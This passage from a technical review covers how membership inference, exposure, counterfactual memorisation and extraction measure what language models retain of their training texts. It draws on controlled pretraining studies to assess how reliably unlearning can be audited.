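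The tokens whose loss fell most did not help distinguish training texts from unseen ones. They were mostly terms common throughout the collection, and their loss fell about as much in unseen texts. The two groups differed most at tokens that fine-tuning had made *harder* to predict, where loss rose slightly less if the model had trained on the text. Chen and colleagues built an attack that slides short windows along the text and counts the windows in which the fine-tuned model has the lower loss. Each window counts once, however large the difference, so a few extreme tokens can't dominate the score. Across eleven collections, the attack reached an average AUC of 0.839, compared with 0.754 for the best earlier method.

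The extreme tokens in their data were scattered almost at random, so a code of eight adjacent tokens is a special case, and the windows probably help more by smoothing out noise than by finding memorised passages. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) avoids averaging over every token in a different way, by using only the positions where the model's top guess is wrong. Where the guess is right, the original model usually gives the token a high probability too, so those positions contain little evidence about training.

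However, better membership inference doesn't necessarily find the private part of a text. Tao and Shokri (2025), in *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA*, point out that a text of $k$ tokens amounts to $k-1$ predictions, and they give each prediction its own membership score. In texts that contained email addresses, phone numbers and similar details, the average score of a text did not correlate strongly with the average score of its private tokens. The two texts with the highest scores averaged 0.45 and 0.44 overall but only 0.24 and 0.18 on their private tokens, because the model had mainly memorised the rest. An auditor who knows which tokens are private can score those alone. Identifying them is easy for a phone number but much harder when a paragraph reveals who somebody is through a combination of ordinary details.

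### Dependence between tokens

Averaging also discards information about how the token losses vary together. When LiRA uses only the mean loss of a text, it in effect treats the token losses as independent measurements with the same spread. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (Rossi, Aerni and colleagues, 2025) argues that this assumption is plainly wrong for language, where each prediction depends on the tokens before it. For example, a shadow model trained on many postal addresses will tend to have a lower loss on several tokens of an address at once.

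An invented example shows why this matters for a test. Suppose the losses on two tokens each have a standard deviation of 1 across shadow models, with a correlation of 0.9. Training on the text lowers the loss on one token by 1 and leaves the other unchanged. The average loss falls by 0.5, about half its standard deviation, which is hard to detect. The affected token alone gives a signal of one standard deviation. Subtracting 0.9 times the other token's loss removes most of the variation they share and raises the signal to 2.3 standard deviations. The unaffected token's loss helps because it shows how well this particular model predicts text of this kind.

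Rossi and colleagues apply the same idea to all tokens at once. They replace the two bell curves of LiRA with multivariate ones:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\mathbf{s};\ \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{in}}, \boldsymbol{\Sigma})}{\mathcal{N}(\mathbf{s};\ \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{out}}, \boldsymbol{\Sigma})}$$

Here $\mathbf{s}$ lists the scores of all $T$ tokens, and the covariance matrix $\boldsymbol{\Sigma}$ describes how much each score varies and how each pair varies together. For 128 tokens the matrix has 8,256 distinct entries, far too many to estimate reliably from a few dozen shadow models. Rossi and colleagues therefore pull the estimate toward a simple matrix with equal variances and no covariances. They also use one matrix for both the IN and OUT models, which doubles the data for estimating it.

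They tested this on conversations in which people describe themselves. They trained LSTMs, an older and much smaller kind of language model, from scratch, and fine-tuned Pythia 1B, a pretrained model, for seven passes. They trained 64 models of each kind and put each of 10,000 test texts into the training data of half of them. They then attacked every model, using the other 63 of its kind as shadow models. The table gives the share of training texts that each attack identified at a false positive rate of 0.01%.

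| Attack | LSTM | Pythia 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss, separate variances for IN and OUT (standard LiRA) | 0.01% | 2.72% |
| Mean loss, shared variance | 0.01% | 4.09% |
| Token losses, shared variances, no covariances | 0.04% | 20.72% |
| Token losses, shared covariance matrix | 0.87% | 18.81% |

Rossi and colleagues report that their method uncovers up to 87.5 times more memorisation. That figure comes from the LSTM, where detection rose from chance level to 0.87% of training texts. On Pythia the gain was about sevenfold, and the simpler estimator without covariances did slightly better. With separate variances for IN and OUT models, that estimator detected only 2.37%. Most of the improvement on Pythia therefore seems to come from keeping the tokens separate and pooling the variances, rather than from modelling the dependence between tokens.

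Using the covariance matrix can also make the attack worse. Rossi and colleagues repeated the test with random strings of tokens, which models memorise very readily. On the LSTM, the attack with the shared matrix identified 31% of the strings, compared with 95% for the estimator without covariances and 88% for the mean loss with a shared variance. On Pythia, with fewer than 16 shadow models, the mean loss with a shared variance was slightly better than any of the more complex methods, so an auditor who can train only a few shadow models may as well use it.

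### Exposure and counterfactual memorisation

Researchers have several definitions of what it means for a model to memorise a text. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, explain why low perplexity is not enough. Any decent model of English should find "Mary had a little lamb" more likely than "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data. They therefore compare a secret with other secrets of the same form. The tester plants a random sequence, known as a canary, in the training data, for example "The random number is 281265017". After training, the tester ranks the canary by probability among all the sequences $\mathcal{R}$ that could have stood in its place. Its exposure is

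$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |\mathcal{R}| - \log_2 \text{rank}.$$

Nine random digits give a billion candidates, so a canary that ranks first has an exposure of about 30. A number that was not in the training data typically ranks near the middle, which gives an exposure of 1. In Carlini and colleagues' example, the canary ranked first and was about 15 times as probable as the second-ranked candidate, which differed from it in one digit.

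A high exposure does not guarantee that the model will generate the secret. In the same example, the canary began with 2 but the most likely first digit was 0, so a user who always took the most likely next character would have missed it. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) still uses exposure but measures recovery separately for this reason. The method also needs a list of comparable alternatives, which is easy to make for a card number but hard to define for a page from a diary.

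Counterfactual memorisation avoids the need for such a list by comparing models instead of texts. Zhang and colleagues define it for a text $x$ as

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[M(A(S), x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\big[M(A(S), x)\big],$$

where $A(S)$ is a model trained on a random subset $S$ of the data and $M$ measures how well it predicts $x$. This is the with–without gap, except that Zhang and colleagues use the share of correctly guessed tokens for $M$ instead of confidence. Recent work on separating memorisation from generalisation, such as *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026), still uses the same definition.

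Zhang and colleagues estimated how much training on a document raises a model's accuracy on that document. For each collection, they trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Every document was in the training data of roughly 100 models and absent from the other 300, so the same models could be used to score every document. A notice written entirely in capitals scored 0.65, meaning that training on it raised accuracy by 65 percentage points. A report on share options, one of many made from the same template, scored 0.04. Texts that were very hard to predict also scored low, because even the models trained on them had not learned them.

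### Extraction

Extraction concerns what a model can produce, whereas the definitions so far concern the probabilities it assigns. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, describe the most common version, discoverable extraction. The tester splits a training text into a prefix and a suffix, often of 50 tokens each, gives the model the prefix, and checks whether it continues with exactly the suffix. The model usually decodes greedily, always taking the most likely next token, so the result is a yes or no.

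Greedy decoding can miss a text that a user could easily obtain. In one example, Pythia 12B reproduced the first 36 tokens of a suffix, but the correct 37th token was only the second most likely, so greedy decoding chose a different token and the output drifted away from the original. When Hayes and colleagues instead sampled each token from the 40 most likely, in proportion to their probabilities, the model had a 16.2% chance of generating the whole suffix.

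They therefore define a text as $(n, p)$-discoverably extractable if $n$ independent attempts produce the suffix at least once with a probability of at least $p$. Let $p_z$ be the chance of success in a single attempt, which is the product of the probabilities of the suffix's tokens under the chosen sampling method. All $n$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p_z)^n$, so the condition is $1-(1-p_z)^n \geq p$, or

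$$n \geq \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_z)}.$$

At 16.2% per attempt, a user needs 14 attempts for a 90% chance of success. For the access code in the invented email, the user would need about 230 million attempts before training and 5 after it. The tester doesn't have to make these attempts, because one pass through the model gives all the token probabilities. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to models that don't have to generate text from left to right. It multiplies the probabilities of the tokens at the steps where the model recovers them.

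With enough attempts, a model might produce a text by luck, so at a very large $n$ a text the model had never seen could count as memorised. Hayes and colleagues checked this with emails from outside the training data, which the model generated far less often than training emails at every setting they tried. They also define a looser version that accepts near matches, because a letter reproduced with one changed comma still reveals its contents.

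### What a confidence gap can track

Counterfactual memorisation is the only one of these quantities defined as a gap, namely the difference in performance on a text between models trained with it and models trained without it. If the auditor measures performance by confidence, an audit that estimates the with–without gap well will also rank texts by counterfactual memorisation.

Two texts with the same confidence gap can pose very different risks of extraction, because the risk depends on the level of confidence rather than on the gap. If the model has a confidence of $c$ per token on a suffix of $k$ tokens, then the chance of extracting the suffix in one attempt is $p_z = c^k$ under plain random sampling. For 50 tokens, raising confidence from 0.90 to 0.95 increases this chance from 0.5% to 7.7%. Raising it from 0.30 to 0.35 leaves the chance below one in $10^{22}$, which is too low to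 extract the text by sampling in practice.

The before–after gap is useful here if the auditor measures it on a logarithmic scale and only on the suffix. When unlearning raises the mean per-token loss on a $k$-token suffix by $\Delta$, it divides the chance of extraction by $e^{k\Delta}$. For a 50-token suffix, a rise of 0.1 makes each attempt about 150 times less likely to succeed. The gap therefore measures how much harder it has become to extract this exact wording from this prefix. It doesn't measure how easily other wordings can be extracted, or how likely the suffix would be under a retrained model.

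Greedy extraction and exposure follow confidence less closely. Greedy decoding succeeds only if every token of the suffix ranks first, so a single token in second place can break it, as in the Pythia example, while the average hardly changes. Exposure depends on the competing candidates as well as the secret. If unlearning makes every nine-digit number less likely after "The random number is", confidence in the canary falls but its rank stays the same, and a user who can list the candidates will still find it at the top.

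Membership inference can't replace these measures either. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) found no correlation between how easily LiRA identified a pretraining text and how easily that text could be extracted.

### What counts as one sample

All these definitions assume that there is one text to remove. A photograph is a single file, even if near-copies exist, but a person's address may appear in an email, three replies that quote it, a directory and a newspaper article, each time in different words.

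Exact and near-exact copies distort an audit most directly. Among the roughly 38,000 news articles that had at least one near-duplicate, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between the number of near-duplicates and counterfactual memorisation. Removing one copy changes little when the model still trains on the others, so each copy scores close to zero on counterfactual memorisation, even though removing all of them might change the model a great deal. An auditor who tests one copy at a time would find almost nothing to forget, and the provider would pass without doing anything.

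Training on a text also improves predictions on documents that resemble it. Zhang and colleagues found that training on a news agency report about Pope Benedict XVI raised accuracy on that report by 17 points and on a nearly identical version from another website by 12 points. When many similar articles were available, the influence was split among them, and each had little effect.

A model may complete a text verbatim even if every exact copy was removed from its training data beforehand. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, pretrained models on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every document and recorded when it produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters did so for about 152,000 documents. They then deleted every exact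 occurrence of these 50-token sequences from the training data and pretrained a new model from scratch, which still completed up to 40% of the sequences.

Most of the remaining sequences closely resembled other text in the data, such as plant descriptions, citation formats and genealogy pages that differ only in a surname. Liu and colleagues checked a random selection of these sequences and found near-duplicates of every one. They then deleted any passage that shared five consecutive tokens with a memorised sequence. This removed 31% of the training data, but the retrained model still completed about 1% of the sequences, increasingly ones that followed a simple pattern, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment on OLMo-2-1B, removing 1,000 memorised sequences, and noted that the texts the original model had memorised were often software licences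 and other boilerplate.

Liu and colleagues also showed that someone could exploit this. They took texts too recent to have been in a model's training data and fine-tuned the model on up to 2,000 corrupted versions of each. With half of the tokens replaced at random, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to complete one of the originals word for word. A search for long matching passages in the fine-tuning data would have missed that text, although the data clearly contained it in another form. Any rule that defines a sample by matching strings of tokens will therefore miss some sources of the same text, and a rule broad enough to catch most of them will also delete much unrelated material.

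Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Similar Samples*, examined what this means for unlearning in image and language models. For language, they built a question-and-answer dataset with 50 paraphrases of each target and fine-tuned several models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on it. They then applied eight approximate unlearning methods to the target alone. They measured what was left with ROUGE, which scores the overlap between the model's answer and the original.

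Scores on the paraphrases fell after unlearning but stayed above their level before fine-tuning, except in one case of over-unlearning, where the model could no longer answer such questions properly. In almost all cases, the unlearned model's answer to the target question was also closer to the original when the training data had included the paraphrases.

For images, Xu and colleagues used three small collections and made similar samples by altering each target picture. They removed the target by full retraining and by an approximate method, then tried to reconstruct it from the resulting model. After full retraining, the reconstruction still closely resembled the deleted picture when similar pictures stayed in the training data, but little of the target remained when there were none.

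### Retraining as the answer

Xu and colleagues conclude that even retraining can fail to remove a sample's influence. This conclusion depends on their definition of influence as the mutual information between the sample and the model, or how much the model reveals about the sample. A model trained on 50 paraphrases of a sample reveals a lot about the original, whether or not the original was in the data. Under the usual definition, a retrained model has forgotten the sample by construction, and anything it still reveals about the sample comes from data the provider was entitled to keep.

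The usual definition seems better for judging an unlearning method. It gives the auditor a fair target, because a retrained model's confidence already reflects every duplicate, paraphrase and news article in the retain set. It is less satisfying for the person who asked for deletion, who may care more about the information than about where the model got it. Liu and colleagues warn that unlearning alone may not stop a model from generating a particular text, since their own retrained models still did so.

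Retraining also doesn't determine which documents belong in the forget set. The provider has to decide, for example, whether a request to delete an email covers the replies that quote it. The retrained model gives the right confidence for the forget set the provider chose, but it can't be used to check whether that choice was right.

Researchers seldom have a retrained model to compare against. Pretraining even one is often too expensive, as the 2025 membership study by Hayes and colleagues notes, and one may not be enough. Zhang and colleagues found that two training runs differ too much by chance to show the effect of a single document, and the rankings from their small models only became stable with about 100 models or more. Xu and colleagues left retraining out of their language experiments because of the cost, which makes their results harder to interpret. A retrained model would also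 have answered the target questions partly from the paraphrases, so without one there is no way to tell how much of the remaining overlap was a failure of unlearning. Their models were only fine-tuned on the collection, so they could have made the comparison by fine-tuning the original model again without the targets, at a small fraction of the cost of pretraining.

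## Experiments that pretrain language models with known training texts

An audit can show that a model has lost the trace of a text only if training left one. If pretraining on an email barely changes the model's confidence in it, the model will pass the audit whether or not the provider has deleted anything. To measure this effect, researchers need models pretrained with and without the same texts. Two groups trained such models on a large scale in 2025.

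In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) pretrained more than 4,000 GPT-2-style models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. The texts came from C4, a cleaned collection of English web pages. For each experiment, they fixed a pool of texts and trained every model on a random half of it. The largest pool held about 100 million texts, whereas earlier studies had trained on fewer than 100,000. Because about half of the models had trained on any given text, they could run the full version of LiRA, which uses both shadow models that trained on the text and shadow models that did not.

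In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained far fewer but larger models. Their main models have 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens of filtered web text. For each combination, they trained a standard model and a "perturbed" model. The training data differ only in the texts they planted in the perturbed model's data, including book passages, invented biographies, court cases, chats and test questions. They randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer possible counts for the smaller collections of texts. They first removed 7,540 web documents that matched the planted texts, so that the counts would be correct. The planted copies made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus.

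Random assignment removes a flaw that had misled earlier work. Researchers who study a finished commercial model usually don't know its training data, so some of them treated Wikipedia articles from before the model's cutoff date as training texts and later articles as unseen. Membership tests reached an AUC of about 0.8 on such collections, but a test can reach that score by detecting differences in dates and topics. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a membership inference benchmark for models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, checks for this problem with a classifier that uses only the words in a text. If the classifier can separate the two groups without using the language model, a high AUC on a membership test is weak evidence of memorisation. Hayes and Wei chose at random which texts each model saw, so any systematic difference in confidence must come from training on them.

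### One copy, read once

Hayes and colleagues first trained each model for a single pass over its training data, as is common in large pretraining runs. They used about 20 tokens per parameter, which a widely used scaling rule recommends for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computation. They then attacked each size of model with 128 shadow models.

| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
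| 44 million | 0.620 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.678 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

None of the language models reached an AUC of 0.7. The largest had an AUC of 0.55, meaning that a random training text scored higher than a random unseen text only 55% of the time. With at most one shadow model, LiRA reached an AUC of 0.63 on CIFAR-10 classifiers and 0.88 on CIFAR-100 classifiers.

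A lack of shadow models doesn't explain the low figures. On the 140-million-parameter model, doubling the number of shadow models trained with each text from 128 to 256 raised LiRA's AUC by only 0.2%. Another attack, RMIA, also compares each text with a large sample of other texts. It did better than LiRA with four shadow models trained with each text (0.643 against 0.594) but worse with 64 (0.658 against 0.678). An auditor who can train only a few shadow models might therefore prefer RMIA, although neither attack would support a confident verdict on one person's text.

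How the attack summarises the token probabilities matters more. When Hayes and colleagues replaced the mean loss with the mean of the models' raw outputs (logits), the AUC on the 140-million-parameter model fell from 0.678 to 0.576. They regard their results as an upper bound for weaker attacks that use less compute, which seems fair for attacks that also rely on the mean loss. But Rossi and colleagues detected several times as many texts on fine-tuned models by keeping the token losses separate. Nobody has tried that at this scale, so the real upper bound could be higher than the table suggests.

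The AUC also shows no clear trend with model size. It falls sharply at 489 million parameters, recovers at 604 million and falls again at 1 billion. Hayes and colleagues suggest that small differences between training runs may have contributed, or that a different rule for choosing the amount of data would give a smoother curve. They ruled out the learning rate schedule, because changing it moved the AUC of the 140-million-parameter model only between 0.660 and 0.676. The pattern is too irregular to extrapolate from 1 billion parameters to several hundred billion.

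Wei and colleagues tested a larger model, the 8-billion-parameter Hubble model trained on 500 billion tokens. For texts planted once, the AUC was between 0.52 and 0.58, depending on the kind of text and the test. Their tests used no shadow models, because LiRA would have required dozens of models of this size, so a stronger test might detect more. Even so, both groups found that membership tests can barely detect a text the model has read once. An audit would therefore give almost the same result whether or not the provider had deleted such a text.

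### Repetition, corpus size and model size

Repeating the training texts raises the AUC quickly. Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model for two passes over half of its usual data, keeping the total number of tokens the same, and the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. With ten passes over about 7 million texts, the AUC for the 140-million-parameter model rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last. The starting value is lower than the 0.678 in the table, probably because of a different learning rate and variation between runs. When they cut the training set to about 500,000 texts, the AUC was 0.604 after one pass, 0.864 after two, 0.944 after three and close to 1 after 13.

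That last setting resembles fine-tuning more than pretraining, and a membership test that works there may fail on a text used once in training among billions of others. The AUC can also improve without making the test more useful to an auditor who wants to avoid false accusations. Such an auditor needs a very low false positive rate, and at such rates the attack sometimes identified fewer training texts after later passes than after earlier ones.

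Wei and colleagues varied how many copies of individual texts they planted in an otherwise normal corpus, which is closer to how repetition occurs on the web. The next table gives the AUC for separating planted texts from texts of the same kind that they did not plant, again for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. "Loss" is the mean loss of the text. Min-K%++ compares each token's probability with those of the other tokens the model could have chosen, then averages only the lowest scores.

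| Copies | Books, loss | Books, Min-K%++ | Biographies, loss | Biographies, Min-K%++ | Test questions, loss | Test questions, Min-K%++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.545 | 0.538 | 0.571 | 0.529 | 0.580 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.620 | 0.652 | 0.686 | 0.628 | 0.731 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.813 | 0.897 | 0.892 | 0.857 | 0.943 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 0.987 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 0.949 | 1.000 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 0.986 |

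At 64 copies, even the plain loss separates the groups almost perfectly, so shadow models are unnecessary. The best test depends on the number of copies. Min-K%++ is better at 1 and 4 copies, while the plain loss is slightly better at 64 and 256. An auditor usually doesn't know how many copies of a text the corpus contained, and so would have to choose a test without knowing which is best.

Min-K%++ gives an AUC of 0.666 for the book passages when all the repeated texts are pooled. This figure describes hardly any of the passages, because it combines some that the test can barely detect with others that it detects almost every time.

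Wei and colleagues also found weaker memorisation on nearly all their tasks when the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, with the same planted texts and the same number of copies. They recommend diluting sensitive data in a larger corpus, in addition to removing duplicates. On the larger corpus, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised more than the 1-billion-parameter one at every level of repetition, and its memorisation became measurable with fewer copies.

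When Hayes and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same 8.3 million texts, they similarly found that LiRA identified more training texts for larger models. If a developer increases model and corpus size together, the two effects act in opposite directions, which may partly explain why Hayes and colleagues' first set of results shows no clear trend.

The trace does not always weaken as the training set grows. Hayes and colleagues trained 140-million-parameter models for one pass on between 50,000 and 10 million texts. The AUC peaked at 0.753 with about a million texts and was below 0.7 at both ends of the range. With very few texts and a single pass, a model probably takes too few training steps to learn much about any of them.

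They removed near-copies from C4, which cut it from 365 million texts to 350 million, and the AUC hardly changed (0.683 before, 0.680 after). This looks at odds with the effect of repetition in Hubble, but the removal changed only about 4% of the collection. Because the AUC is an average over all texts, it would have looked the same even if a few thousand texts had become much harder to detect.

### When the model saw the text

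Models gradually lose what they learn early in training. For the 140-million-parameter model, Hayes and colleagues compared texts by when they appeared in training. For texts from most of the run, LiRA estimated a probability of about 0.5 that they were training texts, which is no better than guessing. The probability rose only for texts from near the end. The order of the texts was random, so the rise is unlikely to be because the later texts were easier to memorize.

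Wei and colleagues tested how the timing of the texts in training affects memorisation. They trained six models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, planting the texts in only one half or one quarter of each run. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorised them, although intermediate versions had. When the copies came in the last quarter, the finished model had memorised more than a model whose copies were spread over the whole run. Wei and colleagues conclude that developers should put sensitive data early in training.

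In an audit of unlearning, the model's confidence before unlearning can therefore differ a lot between two deletion requests for similar texts. A confidence test may find no trace of a customer's email that was used in the first week of training, while the same email used in the last week could fail the audit. If a provider runs an unlearning method on both emails and reports the average, it will credit the method with forgetting that had already happened, unless it also measures the confidence on both emails before unlearning.

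Text length also matters, although the evidence is only a correlation. Hayes and colleagues compared the 1,000 training texts that LiRA identified most confidently with the 1,000 it most confidently got wrong. The identified texts tended to be longer, with more tokens outside the model's vocabulary and more words that are frequent in one text but rare elsewhere. Averaging over more tokens makes the test less noisy, so part of the effect of length may come from better measurement rather than stronger memorisation. Either way, short messages are harder for an auditor to test than long articles.

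### How verdicts change with the random seed

Hayes and colleagues also examined whether LiRA would classify a single text the same way if the developer had retrained the model on the same data. They trained a 302-million-parameter model 127 times on the same set of about 500,000 texts, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the texts. They attacked all 127 models with the same 128 shadow models. For each model, they set the threshold so that LiRA wrongly flagged a chosen share of unseen texts.

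The overall results were very steady. The AUC was 0.752 with a standard deviation of 0.007. (It is higher than in the first table because the training set was much smaller than the scaling rule recommends for a model of this size.) The verdicts on single texts were much less steady. Let $\theta$ be the share of training runs in which LiRA calls text $x$ a training text. The chance that two runs disagree about it, the flip rate, is

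$$\text{flip}(x) = 2\,\theta\,(1-\theta).$$

The flip rate is 0 if every run gives the same verdict and 0.5 if the runs split evenly. Hayes and colleagues call a verdict a coin flip if a statistical test at the 5% level cannot distinguish $\theta$ from one half. With 127 runs, that means LiRA called the text a training text in 52 to 75 of them. They also counted texts with a flip rate of at least 0.4, which means the less common verdict came up in at least about 28% of the runs.

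| Texts | False positive rate | Coin flip | Flip rate of 0.4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training texts | 2% | 18.4% | 39.8% |
| All unseen texts | 2% | 0.03% | 0.2% |
| Training texts that LiRA identified | 0.1% | 15.4% | 42.2% |

The last row is the most troubling for auditors, who might take a positive verdict at a false positive rate of 0.1% as strong evidence. About 42% of LiRA's correct positive verdicts at that rate were for texts on which it often gave the opposite answer after another training run. The stability of the verdicts on unseen texts is less impressive than it looks, because the threshold flags only 2% of those texts on average, so at most about 4% could have been flagged in half of the runs.

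A coin-flip verdict can still be correct for the model being tested. Hayes and colleagues acknowledge this. They present the flip rate as a diagnostic rather than an attack, because a real attacker has only one model to examine. They argue that a correct guess of this kind gives no reliable reason to believe that the text was in the training data.

The problem is a little different for unlearning, because an auditor wants to know how much influence a text still has, and that influence can differ between runs. Hayes and colleagues suggest that recency may be one cause of the flips. If one run reached the email near the end and another near the beginning, the first model may well have kept more of it. Different LiRA scores for the two models would then be correct, even though both trained on the email. The study's data can't separate such real differences from noise in the test, because there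 is no independent measure of how much one model retains of one text.

The provider should be careful about what it promises the customer. The statement "We found no trace of your email" may be true of the current model but false of the next one, which the provider trained on the same data with a different seed.

Few researchers can afford to repeat this test on larger models. *OLMo-Detect*, which covers models of up to 32 billion parameters, runs every attack with a single fixed seed and notes that the earlier work it follows also reports no results for multiple seeds because of the cost. Its error margins come from resampling the test texts, so they reflect the choice of texts but not how the verdicts would change with another pretraining run.

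### Membership without extraction

Many researchers had treated membership inference and extraction as both being signs of memorisation. Hayes and colleagues compared them on the 140-million-parameter model after one pass through the data. They took the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be training texts, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50.

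Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA most confidently labelled as training data, 713 had been in the training data. This is clearly better than the 500 expected by chance, but almost three in ten of the labels were wrong. Hardly any of the texts were extractable. The easiest to extract had a negative log-probability of about 5. Hayes and colleagues use natural logarithms, so its probability was $e^{-5}$, or about 0.67%, and a user would need roughly 340 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing it. For most of the texts, whether or not the model had trained on them, the negative log-probability was above 100, or less than one chance in $10^{43}$.

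The easiest text had an average confidence of about 0.90 per token, while a text with a negative log-probability of 100 had an average of about 0.14. An average of 0.14 is far too low for extraction, but LiRA works as long as the confidence is slightly and consistently higher than in models that never saw the text.

However, the evidence that the two are unrelated is limited. Almost nothing was extractable from this small model, so there was very little variation in extractability for LiRA's scores to correlate with. Hayes and colleagues also started from the texts with the highest LiRA scores, rather than checking how LiRA ranked the extractable texts.

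In Hubble, Wei and colleagues tested repeated Wikipedia passages on the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. With four copies, the loss was already measurably lower than for unseen passages, but the model didn't reproduce the repeated passages word for word more often than unseen ones until there were 16 copies. These results suggest that as the number of copies grows, a confidence test detects a text before an extraction test does. Both tests succeed on heavily repeated texts, so they would probably agree there.

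Extraction also depends on what the user already knows. With 16 copies of a biography, the same model picked the right personal detail from a list almost every time if the prompt contained most of the other facts, but it was considerably less accurate if the prompt contained only the name. Results for some details, such as email addresses and occupations, differed from those for others in the same biography, so a model can memorise one fact from a document and miss another.

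Wei and colleagues trained another 8-billion-parameter model on varied paraphrases of the biographies instead of exact copies. At high levels of repetition, an attacker who knew only the person's name extracted more details from this model than from the one trained on exact copies. A provider who tested only for verbatim output would underestimate how much an attacker could extract from the paraphrase model.

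Even the direction of the question can affect the score. In the chats that Wei and colleagues planted, each username belonged to a person with certain traits. When the models were given a username and had to pick the right description from ten, they scored close to the 10% expected from guessing. In the reverse test, where guessing would also give 10%, the best model picked the right username 34% of the time for chats planted 64 times. Wei and colleagues therefore treat all their memorisation scores as lower bounds.

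### Unlearning texts that the model saw 256 times

Wei and colleagues also used Hubble to test unlearning. In most unlearning benchmarks for language models, researchers fine-tune a model on some texts and then try to make it forget them. Hubble instead includes the texts in the pretraining data, and every text in the test appeared the same number of times, so differences in repetition can't distort the comparison.

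They randomly split the texts they had planted 256 times into an Unlearn half, which was the forget set, and a Keep half, which the model was supposed to retain. Texts they had not planted formed an Unseen set. They ran the test once with book passages, where they measured the log-probability per token, and once with biographies, where the model had to choose the right personal detail given the text before it.

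They applied three approximate methods to the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, and tried many settings for each:

- Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) pushes the model's internal activations on the forget set in a random direction, while holding them steady on other text.
- Representation Rerouting (RR) trains the activations on the forget set to point away from where they pointed originally.
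- Saturation-Importance (SatImp) raises the loss on the forget set but gives different tokens different weights, depending on how well the model already predicts them and how much they matter.

The methods also trained the model on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, to preserve its general abilities. The goal was for the model to do as badly on the Unlearn half as the standard model, which never saw any planted text, and as well as the original perturbed model on everything else.

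None of the methods reached the target, though SatImp came closest. All of them weakened the model's memory of the Unlearn half, but they also weakened its memory of the Keep half and made its predictions on held-out texts worse. The weaker memory of the Keep half is a clear case of over-unlearning. Because the split was random, the two halves differed only by chance, so the methods must have removed something that the model used for this kind of text in general. Wei and colleagues then replaced WikiText with the Keep half as the text to preserve. The overall pattern stayed the same, and RMU and RR did worse.

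The target they chose differs slightly from a retrained model. A model retrained without the Unlearn half would have trained on the Keep half 256 times and learned the template that all the biographies share. The standard model was trained on neither half, so it may predict the Unlearn biographies less well than a retrained model would, and a method that matched it perfectly would have removed slightly too much.

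Random assignment offers a way to avoid this problem. The Unseen texts are of the same kind as the Unlearn texts, and the perturbed model never trained on them. Its average score on the Unseen set should therefore be close to a retrained model's average score on the Unlearn set, and measuring it takes no extra work. The two targets may be close anyway, because on most of the planted test questions, training on some questions did not help the perturbed models with others they had not seen.

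This estimate only works for averages. It gives a retrained model's average score on a hundred biographies, but not its score on one particular biography, which may be easier or harder than the rest. Wei and colleagues likewise report results for whole sets. Hubble could support a stricter test, since the plain loss perfectly separates individual texts planted 256 times from unseen ones. An auditor could count how many texts in the Unlearn half still score above every unseen text.

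The benchmark is also unusual in using texts with 256 copies, which the model memorizes strongly enough to give the auditor a clear signal to track during unlearning. A typical deletion request would concern a text with only one or a few copies, for which the AUC before unlearning is often below 0.7. For those texts, it would be very hard to tell a successful unlearning method from one that did nothing.

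### Larger models and unusual texts

Both studies can show cause and effect because the researchers controlled the training data, but their models are much smaller than commercial ones. Wei and colleagues point out that Meta trained its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as the largest Hubble corpus, and that many newer models have far more than 8 billion parameters. A larger corpus should make a single text harder to detect, and a larger model should make it easier. Neither study covers a wide enough range of sizes to show which effect is larger at commercial scale.

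The other large gap in the evidence concerns unusual texts. Classifier audits found unusual samples to be most at risk, and an attack's AUC can be 0.55 even if the model has memorised a few texts almost completely after reading them once. The results of Hayes and colleagues are weak evidence that small models don't memorise a large number of texts this strongly. If there had been thousands of them, nearly all of LiRA's 1,000 highest-ranked texts should have been training texts, but only 71% were. However, LiRA estimates the spread of each text's loss from a limited number of shadow models, and an estimate that happens to be too small can produce an extreme score. Some of the 287 texts wrongly identified as training texts may have ranked highly for this reason and pushed strongly memorised texts down the list.

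Wei and colleagues planted a limited range of texts, and their results for single copies are averages over each kind of text. A direct test would be to plant texts that are as unusual as possible, once each, in the training data of a model of realistic size, and examine the result for each text separately.

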